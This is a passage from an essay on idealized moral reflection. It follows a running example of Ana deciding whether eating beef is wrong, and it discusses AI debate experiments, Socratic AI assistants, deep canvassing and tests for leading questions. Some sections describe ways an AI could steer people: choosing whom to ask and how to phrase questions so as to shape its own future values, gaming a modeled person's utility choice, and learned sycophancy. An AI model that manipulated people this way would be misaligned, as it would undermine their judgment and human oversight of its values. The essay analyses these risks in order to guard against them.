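Carlsmith raises three difficulties for relying on a person's present attitudes in this way. The person may be as torn about the conditions as she is about beef. Even if she isn't, it is unclear why her opinions about method should overrule her other opinions. And if the conditions can't be wrong, she has no way to object when they lead her to give up something she cherishes.

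Ana's present standards could also block moral progress. Yudkowsky asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. He thinks that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and that some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. Ana's conditions should therefore restrict methods, not conclusions. Even so, she might ban a method to avoid a conclusion, for example by banning films because she suspects they would weaken her love of steak.

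Yudkowsky has a way to make such self-serving rules less likely. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid ruining the future. He asks what advice he would give them for catching their own deepest errors, then takes it himself. Similarly, Ana could write conditions for a cousin who ranches cattle and is sure that eating beef is fine, while he writes conditions for her. They would keep only the conditions that both would accept for themselves, which would include a ban on lying but not a ban on listening to ranchers.

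Developers already publish rules about how their AI systems may influence people. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude allows the model to change people's beliefs by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making well-reasoned arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. The constitution also treats it as a warning sign if Claude influences someone in a way that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing or that the person would be upset to discover.

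The warning sign is a rough version of endorsement. A company can't ask every user for a list of conditions, so it relies on a guess about what the user would object to. In the example of the altruist and his novel, the guess depends on whether one imagines him objecting before or after he reads it. The constitution also asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives and encourage independent thinking, partly because a system that talks to so many people could shift a whole society's opinions.

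### Opposing advocates

In a debate, two advocates argue for opposite answers, each can attack what the other says, and a judge who knows less than either decides. A supplier that wants Ana to give up beef can leave out the fireworks that would weaken her principle about suffering, but an opponent who wants her to keep eating beef has good reason to bring them up.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had people judge factual claims after hearing either two AI advocates or a single AI advisor. On claims about COVID-19, the debates made people about 10 percentage points more accurate. People who started with mainstream views benefited more than skeptics.

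Earlier experiments mostly used questions about stories that the judges hadn't read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had human debaters who knew the story show judges short quotations from it. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

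The idea for these experiments comes from *AI Safety via Debate* by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018). In their small demonstration, a program had to recognize a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random and 89% when two opposing debaters chose them. They also argued that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle much harder questions through debate than by checking a single argument.

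Ana's trouble with long arguments, where small chances of error add up, shows why that might be so. In a debate, the opponent can point to the step he thinks is wrong, and Ana has to judge only that step. But this works only if he can find the bad step.

We can estimate what a debate would add if these accuracies held for moral questions. Suppose the designer and Ana both start with a credence of 0.3 that eating beef is wrong, and Ana finally judges that it is. The designer's credence should then rise to 0.252 / 0.364 ≈ 0.69 if she is 84% accurate, but only to 0.222 / 0.404 ≈ 0.55 if she is 74% accurate.

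The accuracies might not hold here. The researchers scored their judges against known answers, and there is no agreed answer about beef. Debate may also help mainly by giving judges information. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat a single randomly assigned advisor on every task they tried. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. An idealized Ana who already has all the facts might therefore gain less than the people in these studies.

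The order in which advocates speak can also matter. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro et al., 2025) tested debates on subjective questions and found a significant bias toward whichever AI spoke second. A designer can handle that by running each debate in both orders. An assumption that the advocates share is harder to deal with. If both assume that only pain matters, neither will ask Ana whether it is wrong to kill a calf painlessly.

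### A supplier with no stake and no forecast

A supplier that gains nothing from Ana's conclusion has no motive to steer her. But it can come to have a stake in her conclusion without anyone intending this. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) describes an AI that learns its own future values by asking people questions. The AI could influence the answers by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they were tired, or using ambiguous words.

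The same problem would arise if the AI that supplied Ana's arguments later had to carry out her conclusion. "Eating beef is permissible" might be much easier to act on than "eating beef is wrong", which could require feeding billions of people differently. So one system should supply the arguments and another should act on her conclusion.

A supplier with no stake in what Ana concludes could still steer her by accident. If its training rewarded it whenever people said an explanation was helpful, it might have learned to say whatever pleases them. It could then lead Ana toward a pleasant conclusion.

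A stricter rule would keep the supplier from knowing what Ana currently thinks or predicting how an argument will affect her, so it couldn't search for the argument most likely to persuade her. But a good teacher needs to know what the student has misunderstood, and the supplier could hardly have thought of the bicycle without knowing why Ana thinks she has no part in what happens to the calves.

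The designer could divide the work between two programs. One would choose the topics without seeing Ana's answers, and the other would see where she was stuck but could only explain the topic it was given. This would make it much harder to tailor the arguments to a conclusion. The list of topics could still be biased, because the first program may have learned from people who had already made up their minds about beef.

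### Reflection without a supplier

A designer could also do without a supplier altogether. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, set out a goal of this kind for an AI. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a way to work out what is good instead of listing what is good. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives the general form, where w is a possible world and U(w) is its value:

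U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) summarizes how Christiano defines U, a utility function that scores outcomes numerically. He starts with a mathematical model of one human brain and specifies an environment in which it spends centuries reflecting on what is good. U is whatever utility function the modeled person settles on.

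This can define U even if nobody can calculate it. The blog post compares U to the number of primes below 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but very hard to compute exactly. An AI might still estimate what the person would conclude, much as mathematicians can estimate that number without listing the primes.

The AI must not be able to send messages to the modeled person, because it will be scored by the U she chooses and would do better if she chose one that was easy to satisfy. But it is hard to keep out every other source of arguments for centuries. With that much time and a powerful computer, she might build her own AI to help her think, and would then have to decide which of its arguments to trust.

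She could also go wrong on her own, by rationalizing the whole time or by becoming strange after so long in an artificial environment. Christiano doesn't think the proposal adequately solves the problem of controlling AI. He claims only that, as far as he knows, it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the engineering decisions still contain hidden value judgments. One such decision is whether the modeled brain should be able to get hungry. The post's author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but being able to go hungry may be part of what makes people care about the suffering of others. The designer also has to choose whose brain to model and how long to run the simulation. The post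 argues that each choice could change the result, and that people have much better intuitions about right and wrong than about how many centuries a simulation should last.

### Discounting distant conclusions

A designer could limit the harm bad arguments do, without blocking them, by giving less weight to conclusions that the actual Ana would find hard to understand. Yudkowsky's version, described earlier, discounts instructions to act more steeply than instructions to stop.

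Suppose that each step Ana can't follow halves the weight of a recommendation to do something but reduces the weight of a warning by only a tenth. After five such steps, a recommendation has 3% of its original weight and a warning has 59%. The procedure would then give almost no weight to idealized Ana's conclusion that people should replace cattle with engineered animals that enjoy being eaten, but it would give substantial weight to her warning that people will bitterly regret building those animals.

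A supplier that wanted nothing to change could exploit this by persuading her to warn against every alternative to current practice. The rule favors whatever people are already doing, so it protects the calves from a bad new plan but not from the hot iron already in use.

Yudkowsky demoted the rule later in the same essay because he had come to think that the starting procedure should be as easy as possible to replace, in case its designers had made a mistake. If every change requires broad agreement, so does removing that requirement, and people may never be able to do it. He still thought the discount might be a good rule for a world to adopt after the starting procedure had finished.

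### A thousand runs

These rules all concern the arguments, who supplies them, or how much weight the result gets. A designer can also run the procedure many times to see how much the results vary. Suppose he runs Ana's reflection 1,000 times with the same arguments, randomly changing their order and wording each time.

If the idealized reasoner concludes that eating beef is wrong in 970 runs and permissible in 30, the spread is low. Two runs picked at random would agree 94% of the time, so her answer hardly depends on how the supplier phrased things.

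If 520 runs conclude that eating beef is wrong and 480 conclude that it isn't, the spread is close to its maximum. Two random runs would agree only about half the time, and a thousand coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The designer shouldn't report that Ana thinks, by a narrow majority, that eating beef is wrong.

The designer can still learn why the runs disagree. Suppose that 500 of them began with the argument about suffering, and Ana condemned beef in 470 of those. The other 500 began with the argument that nothing most decent people do every day can be seriously wrong, and she condemned beef in only 50. The total is still 520, but her answer depends almost entirely on which argument she hears first. The designer could show her a transcript from each group and ask whether either reaction was a mistake.

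Low spread doesn't prove that nobody steered her. If the supplier left out every argument for beef, all 1,000 runs would be biased in the same direction, however the remaining arguments were ordered and worded. A competent manipulator would probably make sure its arguments worked in any order.

Low spread can even be a reason for suspicion. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 20% chance that the supplier is steering Ana. He expects a steering supplier to produce at least 95% agreement nine times in ten, and an honest one to do so half the time, because beef is a hard question. After seeing the 970 runs, he should raise his probability of steering to

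(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.58 ≈ 0.31.

If agreement had been below 95%, he should have lowered it to 0.02 / 0.42, or about 0.05.

He would learn more by asking another supplier, built by people with different views about beef, to choose its own arguments and run 1,000 more reflections. If that gives 960 to 40 in favor of eating beef, each supplier has produced low spread, but at least one has led Ana to a false conclusion.

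### Choosing the procedure

Carlsmith's broader objection applies even if every supplier is honest. A designer has to decide how much weight Ana should give to simple principles relative to her intuitions about particular cases, and whether she should reflect when calm or angry. If the procedure defines what is valuable for her, there is no independent truth that would make one choice more accurate than another. So these choices are evaluative, and they may affect her answer as much as any argument would.

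Adding more checks doesn't remove the need to choose a rule. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years, taking each step only if another ten copies have thought about it for a thousand years and endorsed it. One can still ask why there aren't a hundred copies, or whether someone should check the checkers. Any stopping point looks arbitrary if the result is supposed to be the final truth about what that person should value.

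One reply is to borrow the standards that work in fields where we can check the answers. If simple theories tend to be true in physics, perhaps Ana should prefer simple moral principles. Carlsmith asks why a method that is good at finding independent truths should also be used in ethics, where, on this view, there are none.

A more promising reply is that many procedures will agree, so the choice among them may not matter much. Carlsmith accepts this for extreme cases, since hardly any plausible idealized version of him would devote itself to eating as many bricks as possible. Agreement on beef would be more informative, because people disagree about it now. But if Ana already has a firm conviction, she may not want to give it up just because most procedures would lead her to reject it.

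Others propose idealizing Ana in small steps. The actual Ana would approve one modest improvement, such as more sleep and a year to read, and the improved Ana would approve the next. This suits someone who only wants better judgment than she has now. But each approval is itself an evaluative choice, and as with the film, a series of acceptable steps could lead to a result she would have refused.

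Yudkowsky accepts that designers will choose among procedures and tries to limit how much they can gain by it. He would let them try a few plausible definitions of what people want, as long as they judge each only by whether it gives a coherent answer and take the first that is good enough. A "Last Judge" could then review the outcome and approve it or shut the project down, but not edit it. He suggests about three attempts and warns against going through sixteen.

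The limit matters because a designer who tries another procedure whenever he dislikes the answer can usually find one he likes. If each procedure independently has a 50% chance of concluding that eating beef is permissible, a designer who wants that conclusion has an 87.5% chance of getting it at least once in three attempts. With sixteen attempts, his chance of never getting it is about 1 in 65,000.

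Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves are better treated as advisers than as authorities. Ana could learn what several of them think, trust the ones whose reflection she admires, and still decide for herself about beef. To allow this, the designer would have to tell her which rules each version followed and where their conclusions differed, instead of giving her a single answer.

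## Asking questions instead of giving arguments

A supplier could also use Socratic questioning, in which it asserts nothing and asks Ana questions that lead her to a conclusion through her own answers. A rule of only asking questions is stricter than Gibbard's Socratic influence, which lets a speaker state an argument as long as the listener accepts it on her own.

If the supplier only asks questions, it makes no claims that Ana has to decide whether to believe. The supplier also doesn't need to know which moral premises are true, so the rule looks usable even when the procedure defines the answer. Questions might also correct mistakes that facts can't. Ana never compared her beef with a stolen bicycle, and "Would you buy a stolen bicycle?" could be enough to make her compare them.

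### Doubling the square

The best-known example is in Plato's *Meno*. Meno doubts that people can discover anything they don't already know. Socrates replies that learning is recollecting what the soul knew before birth. To demonstrate, he questions a boy enslaved in Meno's household who has never studied geometry. He draws a square with sides of 2 feet and an area of 4 square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be.

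The boy says the sides must be twice as long. But a square of side 4 has an area of 16, four times the original. Socrates gets him to agree that the side must be longer than 2 and shorter than 4, so the boy tries 3, which gives an area of 9. When Socrates asks again, the boy swears that he doesn't know.

Socrates then makes a square of side 4 from four copies of the original and draws a diagonal across each copy, so that the diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. The tilted square contains half of each copy, so its area is 4 × 2 = 8. The boy points to the diagonal as the side they were looking for.

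| Stage | What Socrates supplies | What the boy supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Side 4 | The larger drawing | The guess, and the observation that the area is four times as large |
| Side 3 | The hint that the side is between 2 and 4 | The guess, and the area of 9 |
| Getting stuck | Permission to point to a line instead of giving a number | The admission that he doesn't know |
| The diagonal | The diagonals, and the suggestion that each cuts a copy in half | The count of the halves, and the area of 8 |

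The diagonal is √8 feet long, or about 2.83. No fraction equals √8 exactly, so the boy could have gone on guessing lengths forever. Socrates had the idea of drawing the diagonals, which solved the problem.

Socrates invites Meno to catch him teaching the boy instead of asking for the boy's opinions. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reconstruct Plato's argument with the premise that nobody told the boy what to say during the questioning. Some readers reject that premise and think the scene shows only that leading questions are a good way to teach mathematics.

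However, the boy doesn't simply agree with whatever Socrates seems to want. He gives two wrong answers, and when Socrates asks how large the tilted square is, he says he doesn't understand, so Socrates has to break the question into smaller ones. Vlastos (1965) observes in *Anamnesis in the Meno* that the dialogue offers a rare chance to compare a philosophical theory with the data that supposedly support it. The data here seem to support a more modest claim than recollection, which is that the boy can recognize a solution once somebody shows it to him and can check it by counting half-squares.

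Ana may be able to recognize a good moral argument in the same way. But the boy could count the half-squares in the drawing, which would have exposed a wrong answer if Socrates had led him to one. Ana has nothing like that to check against, so she may never find out if a questioner leads her to a wrong answer about beef.

Even in geometry, Socrates says that the boy's new opinions are like a dream, and that the boy will have knowledge only after someone has asked him the same things many times and in different ways. A designer could question Ana again a month later, starting from a different animal.

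### Advisors and assistants

Several philosophers have designed AI systems, mostly on paper, to help living people make better moral decisions. They disagree about how much such a system should tell its user.

Some proposals would have a machine decide and people obey. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, call this "exhaustive enhancement". They object that there is no agreement on which ethical theory to build in, that the system could malfunction, and that people who only obey would lose the ability to judge for themselves. They also think it would stop morality from changing. If such a machine had existed in the nineteenth century, it would have repeated that century's views of slavery, and users who deferred to it would never have challenged them.

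They also doubt that a computer can make moral judgments at all. They imagine Geoff, who likes mussels and finds some unfamiliar animals that look like them. If one of the animals said "cook me" as he was about to drop it into boiling water, he might be moved to stop, but a computer would keep applying criteria its designers chose in advance. This seems more convincing against a system with a fixed checklist than against a modern chatbot, which would probably notice that the animal had spoken.

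*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu 2017) proposes a machine that advises users based on their own principles. Like Firth's ideal observer, it is consistent and free of emotion, but its advice has the form "if *these* are your principles, then you ought to do *x*." If Ana says she cares about animal welfare, it can find her a restaurant that buys no meat from intensive farms, which she wouldn't have time to do herself.

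The advisor asks questions too, mainly to learn what the user values. Few people could describe their own moral theory, so the advisor would ask users what they consider right in various situations and work out rules from their answers. A panel of experts would add some limits, such as never advising anyone to kill or steal. Users could also choose a ready-made version, such as one programmed by Catholic experts.

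Giubilini and Savulescu expect some of the advice to be unwelcome, and they count this as a benefit. Someone who claims to be a utilitarian might learn that she should give away most of her income. She could then give more than before, or realize that she isn't really a utilitarian.

Lara and Deckers reply that a user who only accepts or rejects recommendations doesn't have to understand how they follow from her values, and is unlikely to question the values themselves. Ana's case suggests that this is a serious problem for an idealization procedure. If her parents taught her that farm animals don't count morally and she tells the advisor so, the advisor will help her find a good steak without prompting her to question that belief.

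Their own proposal is a Socratic assistant with no list of values. The user always gives the first answer to a moral problem and has the final word. In between, the assistant may do six things, which in Ana's case might look like this:

- **Check facts.** It tells her if her view depends on a false belief about cattle.
- **Clarify concepts.** It asks what she means by "suffering" and warns her if the word has several meanings.
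- **Examine logic.** It points out a fallacy, or two of her judgments that contradict each other.
- **Test plausibility.** It describes how the main ethical theories treat the question and alerts her if she is departing a long way from common sense.
- **Watch her condition.** It warns her if she is too tired or hungry to think well.
- **Help her act.** Once she has decided, it suggests how to carry out the decision.

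Much of this questioning is assertion. Of the sample questions Lara and Deckers list, "Why?" and "Is this your last reason?" leave the content to the user. But "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?" includes the claim that it has none, and "Do you know that this is not a common value?" gives her information about what other people think, just as "most ethicists condemn eating beef" did.

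A supplier that may only ask questions can still convey anything, because a question can assume a claim. "When did you realize that eating beef was wrong?" assumes the verdict that eating beef is wrong. A designer could deal with this by listing what each question assumes and applying the rules for facts and arguments to those assumptions. "Why?" would pass, because it assumes only that Ana has a reason.

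### A neutral Socrates

*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) develops the assistant further under the name SocrAI. It would have no opinion on what is right but would hold users to standards of reasoning, such as consistency, precision and respect for the evidence. To avoid influencing users emotionally, it would have no human or animal form and wouldn't imitate their moods. Users could pause the conversation at any time and ask where its information came from. SocrAI could also use virtual reality to let them see a situation from someone else's position. Lara considers this neutral as long as it conveys what the other person feels without making the user want to help.

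Lara considers the objection that such an assistant would produce sophists, people who are better at arguing but no better morally. He replies that many popular moral positions couldn't survive a demand for consistency, clear concepts and good evidence. That is probably true, but it doesn't settle Ana's question. Someone who holds that no animal's pain matters, including her own dog's, could pass all of Lara's tests and keep eating beef. Lara accepts that several incompatible positions may survive these tests.

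Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, think neutrality is the wrong goal. The real Socrates "was a philosopher, not a neutral librarian", and people learned from arguing with someone who had a point of view. They also see a dilemma for any system that assists a user's own judgment. If it only makes her more consistent and better informed, it can't help much when her values are bad. If it pushes her toward better values, she has to obey it or stay as she was, so it is again a machine that gives her the answers.

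Their solution is to have many AI mentors, such as a virtual Socrates, a virtual Confucius and a virtual Epictetus, who argue with the user and with one another. This has some of the advantages of two-sided debate. Ana would expect Epictetus, a Stoic, to argue for Stoic views and could discount what he said accordingly, whereas a supposedly neutral questioner might have opinions she didn't know about. However, someone still has to choose the mentors, and a panel of philosophers who all ate meat might never mention the calves.

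Volkman and Gabriels also discuss an experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt that suggests a risk in asking "Why?". Haidt described a brother and sister who secretly have consensual sex once, using contraception. Most people said it was wrong but struggled to explain why, and many kept their judgment even after every reason they gave had failed. Someone more obliging might have given it up. If an idealized Ana dropped every belief she couldn't defend on the spot, she would lose some good ones, because people can be right about things they explain badly.

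Recent criticism has focused on chatbots. In *Limitations of Computational Morality*, Richter (2026) cites evidence that newer versions of ChatGPT mostly give utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, which users may not realize. He also worries about sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with its user. Good friends and teachers sometimes resist our ideas, and he thinks people need that resistance to develop critical judgment.

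Sycophancy is the opposite failure from leading Ana. A questioner that followed her answers too closely could spend a year helping her elaborate a rationalization that came from her family of ranchers. To help her, it sometimes has to ask a question she wouldn't have thought of, such as the one about the bicycle. Somebody chose that question because they could see where it led.

One response, which Richter attributes to Lara and Rodríguez-López, is to use "Socratic" nudges. These warn the user when a bias may be affecting her or when conditions are bad for thinking, and they must be neutral, transparent and easy to resist. Another response comes from Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), who argue in *Rage against the authority machines* that a moral advisor improves people's motivation by inspiring them to act morally, not by telling them how to act. But an inspiring supplier could be just as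 hard to resist as an authoritative one.

### Testing Socratic assistants

There is much more writing about how to design Socratic assistants than evidence about how they affect people's moral views. Richter notes that the designers of one recent system, a language model personalized to act as a user's "digital ethical twin", call their contribution purely theoretical.

Some teachers have begun to build Socratic tools. *AI-driven formative assessment and adaptive learning in data-science education* (2025) describes a virtual teaching assistant with Socratic prompts for lessons on data ethics. In one, students consider what would happen if a data scientist knowingly discarded conflicting data, and how this might affect trust in the research. The question is reasonable for a class, but a student can guess the expected answer from its wording.

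Experiments on AI moral advice have mostly tested statements rather than questions. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), the researchers gave people advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. They attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or an unnamed moral advisor, and included an argument in only some cases. They analyzed the answers of 1,269 people who correctly recalled the advice and its source. They found that the advice influenced judgments whether or not it included an argument.

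A useful follow-up would present the same reasons to another group in the form of questions. If people's judgments moved just as far in whichever direction the questions pointed, asking questions would not protect them from being steered. It would also help to include a group that got only open questions, such as "What matters most to you here?", because any change in their judgments would have to come from thinking about the problem.

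Questions may be *more* effective than statements at changing what people do. Lara argues that people are more strongly motivated by conclusions they have worked for and regard as their own. This is an advantage if the conclusion is right. But if a questioner has steered Ana to a conclusion, she will defend it as her own, and she won't remember being told anything she could go back and check.

### Deep canvassing

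The best evidence on conversations of this kind comes from deep canvassing, in which campaigners go door to door, ask people about their opinions and experiences without judging them, and exchange stories with them. In 2016, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested it on attitudes toward transgender people. According to ABHM's *Research says calling people racist doesn’t reduce racial bias*, canvassers visited the homes of more than 500 voters in South Florida. In a 10-minute, non-confrontational conversation, they asked voters to imagine being in transgender people's position. Voters in the comparison group talked about recycling instead. The conversations about transgender people reduced prejudice, and the effect lasted at least three months.

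*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) followed this with three larger field experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. In the first, on unauthorized immigrants, some canvassers used only arguments, while others also exchanged stories with the voter. Arguments alone had no detectable effect, but conversations that included stories improved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months. The other two experiments, on transgender people, found effects of about 0.08 and 0.04, according to a summary by the textbook site PoliSciData.

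These effects are small. An improvement of 0.08 standard deviations would move someone from the median to about the 53rd percentile. A campaign that talks to a hundred thousand voters may be pleased with that, but a designer would hardly notice it in Ana. The chatbots in the political experiments moved people much further at first, though most of that effect faded.

Deep canvassing mixes several techniques, so these results don't establish that the questions caused the effects. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman 2023) tested three of them separately. In analogic perspective-taking, the voter thinks of a similar experience of her own. In vicarious perspective-giving, she speaks about someone else's experience on that person's behalf. In perspective-getting, she hears about the experiences of someone in the group. The evidence supported perspective-getting,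 in which the voter mainly listens.

So it may be the canvasser's story that changes people's minds, while the questions make them willing to hear it. In the terms used for Ana, the story would be closer to a vivid fact than to a question. The trials do establish that a respectful conversation built largely on questions can change people's minds in a direction somebody else chose. The canvassers didn't judge anyone, but they knew beforehand which way they wanted the voter to move. Most people would consider less prejudice an improvement, but that is a judgment about the outcome, and the same techniques might also produce a worse one.

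### How questions select

A questioner can change Ana's view a lot by choosing which of her own memories come to mind, just as a supplier could by choosing which true reports to show her. Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.3 that eating beef is wrong, and she remembers four distressing scenes that each double her odds and four peaceful ones that each halve them. Questions about only the distressing scenes would raise her probability to about 0.87, and questions about only the peaceful ones would lower it to about 0.03.

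Ana, like most people, responds to whatever she happens to be thinking about, whereas a perfect Bayesian would already have taken all eight memories into account. When a supplier chose which reports to show her, she at least knew that they came from somebody else. Now all the evidence is her own, so she has less reason to wonder who selected it.

### Two conversations with Ana

Suppose a questioner asks Ana why she thinks eating beef is all right. She says that the farm would raise its calves whether or not she bought any. The questioner asks if there is anything she refuses to buy even though her refusal makes no difference, and she says ivory. The questioner asks whether beef is like that. She isn't sure, because nobody needs ivory, but beef is food. The questioner asks whether anything matters to her that hasn't come up yet. She says that her uncle is a rancher and she doesn't want to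 call him a criminal. The questioner stops asking about ivory and asks what her uncle does with his calves. Ana doesn't know, and decides to find out before she answers the original question.

Another questioner first asks Ana whether it is wrong to cause serious suffering for a small pleasure, and she says it is. Asked whether burning off a calf's horn buds causes serious suffering, she says it does. "And isn't the taste of beef a small pleasure?" She says it isn't just the taste, because her family has always had a roast on Sundays. "But they would still come if you made a lentil stew, wouldn't they?" She supposes so. "So what is left, apart from the taste?" She says there is nothing left. "Then how can it be right to buy beef?" She supposes it can't be.

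The second conversation is more or less the four-line argument about suffering, put as questions. It may even be a good argument, but a questioner with the opposite aim could do the same thing more quickly. Suppose the questioner asks Ana, "Do most decent people do something seriously wrong every day?" She says no. "Do most decent people eat beef?" She says they do where she lives. "Then how can eating beef be seriously wrong?" She supposes it can't be.

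### Signs of a leading question

The conversations differ most clearly in how the questioner uses Ana's replies. When she mentioned her uncle, the first questioner changed the subject to him. When she mentioned Sunday dinner, the second asked one question about it and went back to its list. A designer can test whether a questioner uses the replies by rerunning a conversation with one of Ana's answers changed. If the next five questions stay the same, the questioner didn't use that answer.

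A skilled questioner could pass this test and still be leading her, by adapting each question to her answers while steering toward a fixed conclusion, much as a car's navigation system changes the route after a wrong turn but keeps the same destination. So the designer also has to check which conclusions the conversations reach.

The first questioner asked Ana what it had left out, while the second never invited an objection and asked mostly yes-or-no questions. But an invitation can be a formality, so it counts for more if one of Ana's objections has changed the course of a conversation.

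The designer can also find out how readily Ana agrees by occasionally suggesting a step that doesn't follow. Suppose she says yes to 95% of good steps and 60% of bad ones, and half of all steps are good. When she says yes, the probability that the step is good is only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61. If she accepted only 5% of bad steps, the probability would be 0.95. The boy in the *Meno* was fairly good at not agreeing too readily, since he said so when he didn't follow.

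The most informative test is whether the questioning could have led to the opposite conclusion. First, Ana's answers should be able to change the result. A version of Ana who thinks cattle feel a great deal and one who thinks they feel almost nothing shouldn't always reach the same conclusion with the same questioner. Second, the questioner's wishes should make little difference. Suppose the designer secretly tells one questioner to hope that Ana condemns beef and another to hope that she doesn't, and runs each 100 times. If she condemns it in 85 runs with the first and 20 with the second, the questioners' wishes have changed the result by 65 percentage points. If she condemns it in 55 and 50, their wishes have had very little effect.

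Socrates would probably have passed the second part. However many leading questions he had asked to convince the boy that a side of 3 feet doubles the square, the boy would still have counted nine square feet instead of eight.
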